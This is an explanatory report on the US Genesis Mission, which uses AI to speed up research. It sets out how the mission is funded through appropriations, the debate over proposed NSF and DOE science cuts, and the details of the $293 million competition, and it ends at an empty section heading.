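# The Genesis Mission and US Science Budget Cuts

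## What the Genesis Mission is and how federal science is funded

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy (DOE), which runs 17 national laboratories, leads it. Its stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within ten years. In April 2026 its director, Darío Gil, was promoting a $293 million competition for research teams in Washington. That same month, the White House was asking Congress for multibillion-dollar cuts to the agencies that fund most basic science. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, published by Tech Policy Press, examined this tension. Whether the cuts undermine the mission depends partly on what happens after the request, because a president's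 budget does not itself spend money or cancel funding.

### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes "a national effort to accelerate the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery". The Department of Energy (DOE) is to train AI models on the government's scientific data, which the order calls the largest such collection in the world. DOE is also to build AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own, to test hypotheses and automate parts of the research. The data, models, supercomputers and robotic laboratories together make up the American Science and Security Platform.

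The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb and from which DOE and its laboratories partly descend. The White House press release *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) also invoked the Apollo programme. Gil (2025) qualified the Manhattan Project comparison in *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community*, telling laboratory staff that the government had run that project alone and in secret. Genesis would need companies and universities, he wrote, because the private sector now accounts for two-thirds of the roughly $1 trillion the country invests in research and development each year.

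The mission's best-known target is for American scientists and engineers to double both their productivity and their "impact" in ten years. The target comes from a Department of Energy press release, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), issued the same day as the order, and is not in the order itself. In a letter four days later, Gil gave the national laboratories half that time. Neither document defines productivity or gives a baseline year. *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists how to define and track research output among the open questions.

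Most of the order consists of tasks for the Energy Secretary, with deadlines that run from the day of signing.

| Time allowed | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available to the mission, including industry's |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models; plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
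| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review laboratories and production sites where AI could direct robotic experiments |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 1 year, then yearly | 24 November 2026 | Report to the president on the platform, its users and its scientific results |

The challenges had to span fields including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. The president's science adviser then had 30 days to review DOE's list and work with other agencies on a longer one. DOE only had to "seek to demonstrate" the platform by the August deadline, and only if it had the money.

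Seven provisions of the order depend on available appropriations, and the order specifies no amount of funding. The only cost it assigns is that of its own publication, which DOE must pay. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, pointed out the lack of funding the next day. So did Scientific American in *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*, adding that the order came at a time of massive cuts to federal research grants. CSIS read the order as a plan to redeploy existing resources, and expected some research programmes to lose funding to the platform.

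Trump could not have written a budget into the order because, under the Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only through appropriations that Congress makes by law. Any later president can also revoke an executive order. Gil has therefore asked Congress for more research funding and for a bipartisan law that would write the Genesis Mission into statute, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

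### Who does what

Trump made the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, responsible for the mission inside DOE, and Wright chose Gil to run it. They can draw on the 17 laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. Gil previously directed research at IBM and once chaired the board that governs the National Science Foundation. As director of the Genesis Mission, he has to build the platform and find the resources for it. He is also DOE's Under Secretary for Science and oversees the Office of Science, which funds large research facilities and basic research, mainly in the physical sciences. Its programmes include particle physics, fusion and biology.

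So Gil both needs money for Genesis and oversees the programmes it might come from. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, he disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is outside this chain of command. It is an independent agency that funds basic research across most fields, largely at universities, and Gil has no say over its budget. NSF is linked to the mission through Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The order gives Kratsios general leadership of the mission and the job of bringing in other agencies, including NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Each agency keeps its own purpose. NSF funds curiosity-driven research, NIH funds research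 to improve health, and DOE serves energy and national security. CSIS found no clear mechanism for deciding whose priorities come first.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, has more power over the money than any of these scientists and advisers. It dates from a 1921 law that required agencies to send their budget requests to the president, who combines them into one request to Congress. OMB helps him prepare that request and, once Congress has approved the money, releases it to the agencies. The Genesis order does not change OMB's budget functions. OSTP and OMB both answer to the president, so the mission and the proposed cuts come from the same White House.

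### From a request to a research grant

Suppose Congress gave a research account $100 million last year, and the agency in charge spent $80 million on university grants and $20 million on AI projects at national laboratories.

The cycle begins with the president's budget request, due by the first Monday in February for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October. Fiscal year 2027, for instance, began on 1 October 2026. Agencies then send Congress detailed justifications for their plans. In *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*, a guide from Congress's research service, Saturno (2023) stresses that the president's budget "is only a request", though it often influences what Congress does. In the example, the president asks for $60 million. Newspapers report a 40 per cent cut, which accurately describes the proposal, but no researcher has lost any funding at this stage.

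Congress then writes its own bills. The House and the Senate each have an Appropriations Committee with 12 subcommittees, and each subcommittee drafts one bill, as Saturno and Lynch explain in *The Appropriations Process* (2022). DOE's research money comes from the energy and water bill, and NSF's from the commerce, justice and science bill, so Genesis and NSF do not compete within one bill. The trade-off between them happens earlier and less visibly, when the full committees divide the total among their subcommittees. In the example, the House bill contains $85 million and the Senate bill $100 million, but neither is law.

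An appropriation becomes law when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. It lets an agency make commitments that the Treasury must pay. If the chambers settle on $95 million, the enacted cut is 5 per cent, not the 40 per cent in the headlines.

Congress often misses the October deadline and passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that usually funds agencies at about the previous year's rate. These laws typically also bar agencies from starting new projects, which tends to favour older programmes over newer ones like the Genesis Mission, which is barely a year old.

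The fiscal year 2027 budget stalled at this stage. The Senate voted 90 to 6, and the House 370 to 48, to extend 2026 funding levels to 11 December 2026, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 23 November 2026) reported that both chambers had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee draft capped Genesis-related work in three DOE offices at about $467.8 million. The two figures cover different things, so the difference between them is not the size of a cut, and neither the request nor the draft has given DOE any money. At the time of Wilkinson's report, DOE and its laboratories were still working at 2026 funding levels.

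### What happens after Congress has voted

Once an appropriation is law, OMB releases the money in instalments to stop agencies from running out before the year ends. This step is called apportionment. Each agency then divides its share among its offices. The *Budget Glossary* (2005) from GAO, Congress's audit office, lists these portions as allotments.

Congress usually appropriates a lump sum for a whole account, which gives agencies a good deal of freedom in how they spend it. Committee reports describe how Congress wants the money used, and agencies tend to follow them, though they are not normally binding. An agency can move money between activities within an account without a new law, which is called reprogramming, but it often has to notify the committees. Moving money between accounts is called a transfer and requires specific permission in law.

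Suppose the agency in the example has $95 million and decides to favour AI. It assigns $35 million to AI projects and leaves $60 million for university grants. The universities lose a quarter of their funding in a year when Congress cut the account by only a twentieth, so the appropriation alone doesn't show most of their loss. How an agency divides its money is especially important for Genesis, because a mission with no budget of its own can grow inside an account whose total barely changes.

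The last step is the award. The agency invites proposals, chooses among them and signs an agreement with a laboratory or university. Signing the agreement obligates the money, and the payments, called outlays, can follow over months or years. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported an early example for Genesis, a $30 million award to Argonne National Laboratory that DOE announced in December 2025. Most of the spending comes after an announcement like this.

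An agency can also award less grant money than it has available. If the agency in the example signs only $45 million in university grants by 30 September, $15 million is left over, and the agency loses the authority to commit it unless Congress made the money available for longer. University funding has then fallen from $80 million to $45 million, or 44 per cent, and Congress enacted only a small part of that cut.

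Agencies generally may not refuse to spend what Congress has appropriated, and the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 sets out the exceptions. A president may ask Congress to cancel money (a rescission). He may also delay spending (a deferral), but only to prepare for contingencies, to capture savings from greater efficiency, or where another law specifically allows it. Disagreeing with a programme is not a legal reason to defer its funding. But agencies also have legitimate discretion over the pace of their spending, so a slow review of proposals can look much like a decision to withhold the money to outsiders, at least until the fiscal year is nearly over.

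An agency can also end a grant it has already awarded. In 2026 OMB proposed new rules for federal grants, and Congress paused them until 11 December. Ngun (2026) wrote in *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* that a number of agencies had begun to adopt parts of the proposal anyway, including political review before an award and broader powers to terminate projects. Ngun works for the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns against the cuts. In *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the foundation accuses the administration of trying to delay and redirect research funding.

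Testing an accusation of that kind requires different records than a dispute over a budget request does. Proposed cuts appear in the president's budget and enacted cuts appear in law, but a grant that an agency never issues leaves no document of its own. The gap shows only when someone compares the agency's awards with its appropriation, or with its awards at the same point in earlier years. That comparison can come too late to help the people affected. A university that expected a grant in January and receives it in September may have let its researchers go in the meantime, even though the agency's accounts for the year show the money as fully committed.

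## What officials and critics said in April 2026

The White House published its fiscal year 2027 budget request in April 2026. The fiscal year would not begin until October, so there were no awards or spending records to check the administration's plans against. The argument about Genesis therefore rested mostly on public statements, and most of the speakers had a stake in the outcome. Their statements are good evidence of what officials wanted and how they justified it, but they can't show that a laboratory lost money or that research slowed down.

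### Gil's case for more money

On 8 April, Gil discussed the mission at CSIS with Navin Girishankar, who runs the think tank's economic security and technology department. Gil has served on the CSIS board, according to the biography published with his letter to laboratory staff. Girishankar had co-written the December analysis in which CSIS warned that the executive order came without new funding. The event page, CSIS's *Can AI Accelerate Scientific Discovery?* (2026), advertised a conversation about supercomputing, quantum technology, partnerships with industry, research security and work with allies, but did not mention the budget.

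Gil said Congress had given the mission "fantastic support" but that keeping the United States ahead of China would take more money, according to Tech Policy Press. He said the need was urgent because AI is changing research quickly and China is moving fast. "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time," he told Girishankar. He acknowledged that the decision belonged to Congress, which was about to review the administration's budget request for his department.

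Gil's most specific complaint was about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity, on which he said he had been particularly vocal. He told a Dell symposium that universities faced the shortage too, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. DOE's laboratories own some of the fastest supercomputers in the world, but DOE bought most of them for simulations, which need very precise arithmetic. AI training needs less precision and runs best on large numbers of specialised chips. At an Amazon Web Services event in June, covered in Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), Gil asked for "a new generation of AI supercomputers" to work alongside the older kind. One new machine, Doudna, should start work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in mid-2027, about a year and a half after Genesis began, with more than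 ten times the performance of the current flagship at the laboratory's computing centre.

Gil said at CSIS that grants are only part of the mission. He also wants tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to learn to work with AI. That goal matters for the dispute over NSF because universities do much of the country's scientific training and NSF pays for a good deal of it.

Later in April, Gil defended the proposed cuts to NSF and to DOE's own research programmes. Semafor's *US top fusion CEO says Washington losing race to China* (2026) reported his argument that the cuts would not derail American work on advanced technology because AI is making research more efficient and private capital is covering the gap. He added that the Genesis budget would grow and that he expected a record number of applicants for the mission's first competition.

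In April, Gil argued both that Genesis needed more public money and that other research could manage with less. Both can be true only if AI projects yield more per dollar than the research the cuts would end, or if companies would pay for that research themselves. Semafor's report contains no figures for either condition. Gil did get his record, with more than 5,000 proposals by June, according to Axios. That number doesn't help much in judging his argument, because researchers apply in large numbers when they are short of other money as well as when a programme is attractive.

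It is also hard to know how far Gil's defence of the cuts reflects his own judgement. He is a political appointee, and appointees rarely criticise the president's budget in public. He is also a former chairman of NSF's board, the first from industry in 30 years. He has spoken more freely about the needs of his own programme, and has grown blunter about them. "We are limited by funding," he told Wilkinson in November, adding that he had no bigger priority in his life than Congress.

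### The critics and NSF's reply

On 22 April, Tech Policy Press published an article by Yuqing Liu, a graduate journalism student at Northwestern University reporting for the Medill News Service. Liu wrote that "significant budget cuts" at the agencies in charge of AI could keep the Genesis Mission from reaching its goals.

Her main critic was Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff at OSTP, the White House science office, under President Biden and now directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. He called the $293 million competition "a good thing to do" but worried that it came alongside a proposal to cut NSF by 55 per cent. The proposed cut was worth about $4.8 billion a year, roughly sixteen times the whole competition.

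Ramzanali argued that Genesis belongs in a larger portfolio of federal research and cannot replace the rest of it. He said that NSF spent decades funding work that led to what people now call AI, and that Genesis is a useful but incomplete follow-up. DOE and NSF do different jobs. The next advance might come from a biologist, mathematician or cognitive scientist who finds a new use for AI, and such people don't necessarily work on the mission's chosen challenges.

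An NSF representative replied that the agency's work complements DOE's, and said that Genesis and the National AI Research Resource were both essential to American leadership in AI. The resource is an NSF-led programme that gives university researchers access to computers, data and models. The representative added that leaders of the two agencies were coordinating, including on education and training.

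This was meant to reassure, but it doesn't answer Ramzanali. If two programmes are complementary, each is worth more when the other is strong, which is a reason not to cut either. NSF could not say more, because the president had just sent Congress a budget on its behalf.

### How much Genesis depends on NSF

Critics argued that cutting NSF weakens Genesis, because advances in AI depend on broad basic research and NSF pays for much of that research.

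In *Darío Gil*, a June interview in Scientific American, Gil himself called federal investment the "irreplaceable and indispensable foundation" of American science. His example was AlphaFold, the AI system that Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins and trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that Brookhaven National Laboratory helped establish in 1971. Over the next 50 years, scientists around the world determined roughly 200,000 protein structures experimentally. AI systems trained on those structures then predicted more than 200 million others in a few years.

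The example fits Ramzanali's argument well, because nobody in 1971 was collecting protein structures for use in AI. A programme that funded only research with an obvious use for AI would have had no reason to start the archive. The example also shows how long basic research can take to become useful to AI. But it is a single success, chosen because it worked, so it can't show how often basic research becomes useful in this way.

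Gil's reply, in effect, is that the private sector accounts for two-thirds of national research and development. But companies spend most of that money on developing products, and few would spend 50 years filling a public archive. Although private money has paid for the largest AI models and could pay for more, it is a poor substitute for public funding of the kind of work in Gil's example.

It is less clear how much of this foundation NSF provides. The agency claims a "long and rich history" of supporting AI research, but it does so in a budget request, where it has reason to present itself well. NSF's budget of about $8.8 billion is less than 1 per cent of the $1 trillion the country spends on research and development, but this comparison understates its importance. Most of the trillion goes on development, and NSF matters far more in university research, particularly in mathematics and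 computer science. Still, Brookhaven is a DOE laboratory, so AlphaFold is better evidence for public funding of science in general than for NSF in particular.

Many of the Genesis challenges, such as fusion and nuclear energy, are closer to DOE's traditional research than to NSF's. Cuts inside DOE could therefore harm work on those challenges sooner and more severely than cuts at NSF. In April, critics focused on NSF, where the proposed cut was largest and easiest to describe, and said less about the DOE programmes that Gil oversees.

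The last step in the argument, that cuts at NSF would weaken Genesis, was the hardest to support in April because the cut had been threatened but had not happened. NSF's funding was about $8.8 billion in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. The $4.0 billion in the article was the president's request for 2027, and a stopgap law has since kept agencies near their 2026 levels. The article's only account of actual harm came from a university department that had limited its recruiting since 2024, before both the request and the mission.

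If Congress made such a cut and kept it in place, the effects on Genesis would probably be delayed. Phase I teams have nine months and Phase II teams have three years, and both will rely mostly on researchers who are already trained and on existing methods. But someone who begins a doctorate in 2027 will typically finish in the early 2030s, well before the ten-year mission ends. A lasting cut to university grants would therefore affect Genesis first through a shortage of young researchers, and only later through fewer new discoveries.

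Gil seems to share the concern about the workforce, though not the explanation for it. At the June event that Nextgov covered, he said of the next generation of American scientists and engineers that "we need more of them, and we need all of them". DOE already had staffing problems when the mission began. CSIS reported in December 2025 that budget cuts and departures had strained the workforce at the department and its laboratories, which also compete with industry salaries for AI specialists.

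### China as a reason to spend

In April, Gil mentioned China mainly to explain why Genesis was urgent. Others in the administration and Congress later made the same argument. At a House science committee hearing in July, Kratsios said that the United States "no longer stands alone as an industrial and scientific superpower". He called Genesis "the crown jewel of American AI for science". According to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), a news report on the hearing, Republicans on the committee repeatedly presented the mission as essential to staying ahead of China, while the parties split sharply over funding.

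Some research supports the premise that China has caught up. Girishankar and Chris Borges wrote in their December analysis that China was matching the United States, and in some areas outpacing it, in scientific publications, research facilities, training and AI-enabled discovery platforms. They said it was advancing in battery chemistry, nuclear energy and quantum computing. In a study quoted by AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, Stanford University researchers concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any US lead" in AI.

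Neither comparison measures quite what Gil was talking about. The Stanford conclusion covered AI as a whole, including the size and performance of models, and a country can have excellent models without using them much in its laboratories. The CSIS analysis is closer to the subject, but it gives no spending figures for either country and no count of Chinese AI-for-science projects or their results. Without that information, it is hard to say how large a Chinese lead Genesis is supposed to prevent or how much money that would take.

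Bob Mumgaard, chief executive of the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, made a narrower complaint to Semafor's audience in April. He said the United States had funded basic fusion science well but lagged far behind China in backing the first commercial-scale plants. His company is trying to build fusion power plants and would gain from such backing. But his account conflicts with Gil's assurance that private capital is covering the gap, and fusion is an industry that the assurance was supposed to describe. The weakness he described is in plant construction, and neither an NSF grant nor a Genesis research award would do much to fix it.

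Much of the Chinese AI spending for which there are figures also goes to industry. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* contrasts narrower Chinese investments across manufacturing and consumer businesses with American hopes for growth, which depend on the most advanced models. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard gives the example of Liuzhou, whose city government invested 200 million yuan, a little under $30 million, in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its machines into local car supply chains. That is about a tenth of the funding in the Genesis competition, but it supports manufacturing, so it is weak evidence of how fast Chinese scientists are making discoveries.

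Even if Gil is right about China, it doesn't follow that the government should favour Genesis over other research. Girishankar and Borges worried about China's publications and trained scientists, among other strengths, and NSF grants pay for both in the United States. Yet the administration was asking Congress to worry about China's scientific strength while also asking it to approve less total funding for American science. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that Kratsios said, on the day he faced the House committee, that overall federal funding for scientific research was set to decline in 2027.

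Girishankar told Axios in June that the goal of strengthening American leadership in science was hard to square with a "four-decade-long reduction in public spend on R&D", unless the country reversed it. Federal research spending has fallen as a share of the economy since the 1980s, as he described, although it has grown in dollars. The decline began long before the 2027 request and continued under presidents and Congresses of both parties, and rejecting one year's cuts would not undo it.

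### Strategic surprise or slow spread

At CSIS, Gil worried most about "strategic surprise", a development by a rival so profound that it would be "beyond your ability to recover". A quantum computer that could break today's encryption would be an obvious example. If such surprises are likely, a few months' lead could matter a great deal, and it makes sense to concentrate money and computers on a short list of problems.

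Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, took a different view in the Tech Policy Press article. He argued that the advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most effectively through research and production, which takes skills, infrastructure and close ties between universities and industry. He bases this argument on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* finds that a country's ability to spread new technologies mattered more than breakthrough inventions, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). In a South China Morning Post interview, reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), he described the contest as a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades.

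Ding has also been less alarmed about China than Gil. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the Senate intelligence committee that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower", judging by how widely it uses new technology. His essay *China's AI Implementation Gap* points to the country's limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. On this view, a rising power is less likely to keep rising if it invents well but spreads its inventions badly.

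That assessment may be out of date. Ding testified three years ago, and China's recent policy looks like an attempt to fix the weakness he identified. Kyle Chan, an AI expert at the Brookings Institution, now says that "China is running a different kind of race", one centred on diffusion (interview cited in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, Culbreth, 2026). If China is getting better at spreading AI, Ding's theory gives Washington more reason to worry than he concluded in 2023, though about China's adoption of AI rather than a sudden breakthrough.

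Gil and Ding are partly answering different questions. Ding's cases show which countries grew rich and powerful over decades, and they can't rule out a military or scientific shock that arrives within a year. Gil offered no estimate of how likely such a shock is. His fear is a reason to spend on large machines and a short list of national challenges, while Ding's history is a reason to spend on teaching many people in many places to use AI. Genesis does some of both, since training tens of thousands of scientists spreads the use of AI. But most of those scientists will pass through universities, and the White House proposed more than halving the NSF grants that help to train them.

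## Where the announced money comes from and who received it

By the time Gil and his critics were arguing in April 2026, DOE had announced two large sums for Genesis, $320 million in December 2025 and the $293 million competition in March. Four more announcements followed between June and October. The six headline figures total almost $7.6 billion, but the mission has less than that to spend. The total counts some money twice and combines funds Congress had already appropriated with plans for later years and computing credits from companies.

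| Date | Announcement | Headline amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First investments in AI for science | $320 million | Existing DOE funds, some from a July 2025 law |
| March 2026 | Competition for research teams | $293 million | Existing DOE funds from fiscal 2026 and earlier |
| June 2026 | Partnership with Japan | $1 billion | Joint pledge with a foreign government |
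| July 2026 | Commitments from over 15 federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Awards, plans, data and facilities; part depends on future appropriations |
| July 2026 | Commitments from the mission's partners | More than $800 million | Computing credits, services and some cash |
| October 2026 | 12 Phase II projects | $159 million | Part of the March competition; later years depend on Congress |

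### Money that Congress had already appropriated

DOE used its early Genesis money mainly to start building the platform. In its request for applications for the March competition, DOE named two core parts: the American Science Cloud, a shared system for data and computing, and the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which prepares scientific data and builds AI models with it. Both carry out section 50404 of the tax and spending law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025. Congress appropriated $150 million in that section, so it had funded some of the same work almost five months before the executive order, which brought no money. The $150 million could cover less than half of the $320 million, and the rest presumably came from DOE's regular research budget.

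The competition also used existing money. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) puts the total at $293.76 million "in prior and current fiscal year funds". The competition opened in fiscal 2026, so Congress appropriated the prior-year money for fiscal 2025 or earlier, before Genesis existed. The department could still use it because Congress lets it keep much of its research money from one year to the next. The six laws the department cited as authority for the competition also predate the mission.

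DOE was therefore repurposing existing money, which is why some researchers suspect that Genesis awards displaced other grants. But the department already had the $293 million and could sign agreements without waiting for Congress, so that sum is more certain than any of the larger ones that came later.

In October, the Department of Energy announced $159 million for 12 Phase II projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The 12 teams came out of the March competition, so the $159 million is part of that competition's cost, not an addition to it. "Super Intelligence" is now the department's term for AI and does not refer to a new kind of system.

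On the same day, DOE announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Those programmes would do more than the competition to prevent the shortage of young scientists that cuts at NSF could cause.

### Pledges from agencies, companies and Japan

Kratsios announced the largest figure, more than $5 billion in federal commitments, on 22 July. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), over 15 agencies will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, will use health records, genetic data and DOE's supercomputers to train models that detect disease earlier. NASA will supply more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes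 and spacecraft. These datasets could be valuable to researchers, but the government had already paid to collect most of them.

The White House did not say how the $5 billion is divided among the agencies or how much of it is new. The defence department's share includes more than $1.3 billion for fiscal 2027, about a quarter of the total. That year had not begun in July, and Congress has still not passed full appropriations for it, so this money is only planned. The same is true of the $1.2 billion the president has requested for supercomputers and related work at DOE. The $5 billion probably also includes the March competition, because the White House presented DOE's newly selected projects in the same announcement.

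An agency can contribute to Genesis by starting a programme or by attaching the Genesis name to one it already runs. Working out how much of the total is new would therefore require knowing what each agency planned to spend on AI before it joined. Brian Stone, the acting director of NSF, promised that his agency would "continue advancing AI for science", which suggests that at least some of its contribution was already under way.

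Most of the organisations behind the $800 million from partners are outside the government. In July, the Genesis Mission Consortium, the mission's partnership body, had 41 industry, nonprofit and philanthropic members, along with all 17 national laboratories and five nuclear weapons sites. Members had promised computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The department gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the total is cash.

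Computing credits are especially useful to this mission. Gil has complained about a shortage of AI computing, and DOE told applicants in March that it expected demand for its machines to exceed supply. But credits are a poor replacement for lost grant money, which pays largely for people, because a laboratory can't pay a doctoral student in cloud credits. A company may also value its credits at the retail price even if they cost it much less to provide.

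Less is known about the Japanese money. In June, the Department of Energy and two Japanese ministries announced what the department called a "historic $1 billion strategic partnership", with Japan as the mission's first international partner. Any money Japan's ministries spend will come from Japan's budget, and Congress would have to appropriate the American part, so the $1 billion can't be counted as funding for American laboratories.

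### How the competition worked

The Department of Energy (DOE) opened the competition on 17 March, in an announcement titled *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026). It invited applications on 21 topics. Seventeen came from the mission's list of 26 national challenges, including fusion, critical minerals and quantum algorithms. The other four covered the platform's needs, such as cybersecurity and updating old scientific software.

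That left nine challenges outside the competition. According to the slides for the Department of Energy's (DOE) *Informational Webinar* (2026), the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), DOE's nuclear weapons agency, would handle the security-focused challenges separately. Gil announced in July that the list would grow to 33 challenges, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). DOE plans to update the topics for a second competition in fiscal 2027.

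DOE divided the 21 topics into 99 narrower focus areas and assigned each to one or more of its offices. Six main offices took part, and the Office of Science had a role in every topic. In April, DOE dropped one focus area because the offices responsible for it had no funding in the competition. The $293 million seems to have been a collection of office budgets, so even a good proposal would have needed an office with money for its subject.

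The competition had two sizes of award. A Phase I team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, including overheads. It must build a research workflow that uses AI and measure what the AI adds. A team might show that its model makes better predictions than existing methods or that automation speeds up an experiment. DOE reviews the results after about six months and expects only "a small fraction" of teams to advance to Phase II. The other projects will end.

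A Phase II award lasts three years and pays three to five times as much per year as a Phase I award. DOE calculated the range by converting its nine-month Phase I awards to annual rates. The smallest award, $500,000, is about $667,000 a year, and three times that is $2 million. The largest, $750,000, is $1 million a year, and five times that is $5 million. Over three years, a Phase II award totals $6 million to $15 million. DOE's original text left out "per year" in all but one place, so until DOE corrected it on 10 April, applicants could have taken the largest Phase II award to be $3.75 million, or five times $750,000.

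A team that thought it had already met the goals of Phase I could apply directly for Phase II. American universities, companies, nonprofits and DOE laboratories could lead teams, and foreign institutions could join but not lead. An institution could lead only one application per focus area, and a researcher only one in total.

The partnership rules make these awards unlike ordinary university grants. A Phase I team had to include institutions from at least two of three groups: DOE laboratories or research facilities; companies; and universities, nonprofits or similar bodies. A Phase II team needed both a laboratory and a company, and DOE encouraged but did not require it to include a university. A professor with no outside partner could not apply, nor could a mathematician whose work fell outside the 21 topics. Ramzanali was worried about researchers like these when he said that Genesis could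 not replace NSF.

Companies could also receive money, though DOE expected their combined share to be no more than about 20 per cent of a project's requested budget. A company had to pay at least 20 per cent of its own research costs. For demonstrations and commercial applications, at least half of the total cost had to come from outside sources.

Teams had only six weeks to prepare between the opening of the competition and the first deadline, 28 April, which DOE later moved to 1 May. Direct applications for Phase II were due on 19 May. DOE also changed its advice on how partners should apply. At the webinar on 26 March, it strongly encouraged them to submit separate, linked applications, but by mid-April it was strongly urging each team to send a single application through its lead institution. On 27 April, DOE told applicants that it was handling "an unusually large number of applications"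 and had changed some of its normal procedures.

The next deadline is 17 December 2026, when Phase I teams must apply for Phase II, according to the Office of Science's listing. DOE selected nearly all of these teams on 22 July and will not review a project until at least six months after its award begins. On that schedule, those selected in July must apply before their reviews, with less than five months of work to report. DOE warned in March that the date could change depending on when the awards started.

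### More than 5,000 applications for 297 projects

The Department of Energy (DOE) selected 278 projects in July. Its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), described the response as the largest to any funding opportunity in the department's history. In October, DOE added 18 projects, 12 in Phase II and six in Phase I, and gave the total as 297.

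With 5,000 applications, 278 projects would be a success rate of 5.6 per cent, and 297 would be 5.9 per cent, or about one in 17. DOE received more than 5,000, so the rate per application is slightly lower. The rate per team may be higher, because under the linked format that DOE first encouraged, each partner sent in its own application, and a team of three could account for three of the 5,000.

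Wright said the number of good proposals pointed to "even greater opportunities for future investment". Demand far exceeded the money available. If 5,000 separate teams had each asked for the minimum of $500,000, they would have needed $2.5 billion, more than eight times what DOE had. But a six per cent success rate means that thousands of groups spent part of the spring writing proposals that failed, and DOE's figures don't show how many of those deserved funding.

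The July and October announcements add up to 296 projects, one fewer than DOE's total. DOE may have counted its largest project, a nuclear energy programme called Prometheus, separately from the 278. That would explain the difference, but DOE's July announcement included Prometheus among the selected projects, and Nuclear Engineering International counted it as one of the 278. DOE may instead have added a project between the two announcements. With 5,000 applications, the unresolved difference of one project changes the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

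A bigger problem with all these counts is that some of the 297 teams that DOE chose may not have received any money yet. DOE had only selected the July projects for negotiation, and it told applicants that it could cancel the talks and withdraw a selection for any reason. Georgia Tech repeated this warning when it announced its own projects.

### Who leads the projects

Universities lead most of the projects that DOE selected in July.

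| Type of institution | Projects led | Share of projects | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 60% | 142 |
| DOE and NNSA laboratories | 87 | 31% | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 7% | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 1% | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 0% | 14 |

Companies are the largest group of participants but lead few projects. This fits the rules, which encouraged teams to include companies but limited their share of the money. Only 16 laboratories took part, but they lead an average of more than five projects each. Brookhaven leads seven and contributes to another 30, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026), which includes the October selections.

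Universities also won at least six of the 12 Phase II projects in October. This is some evidence against the idea that Genesis simply moves research from universities to national laboratories. But the table counts projects, and DOE has not published a matching breakdown of the money. A university that leads a project also shares the award with its partners.

The sums are also small compared with the proposed cuts. If all 168 university-led projects from July received the Phase I maximum and the universities kept all of it, they would get $126 million, less than 3 per cent of the $4.8 billion a year that the White House proposed to cut from NSF.

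### What some of the teams will do

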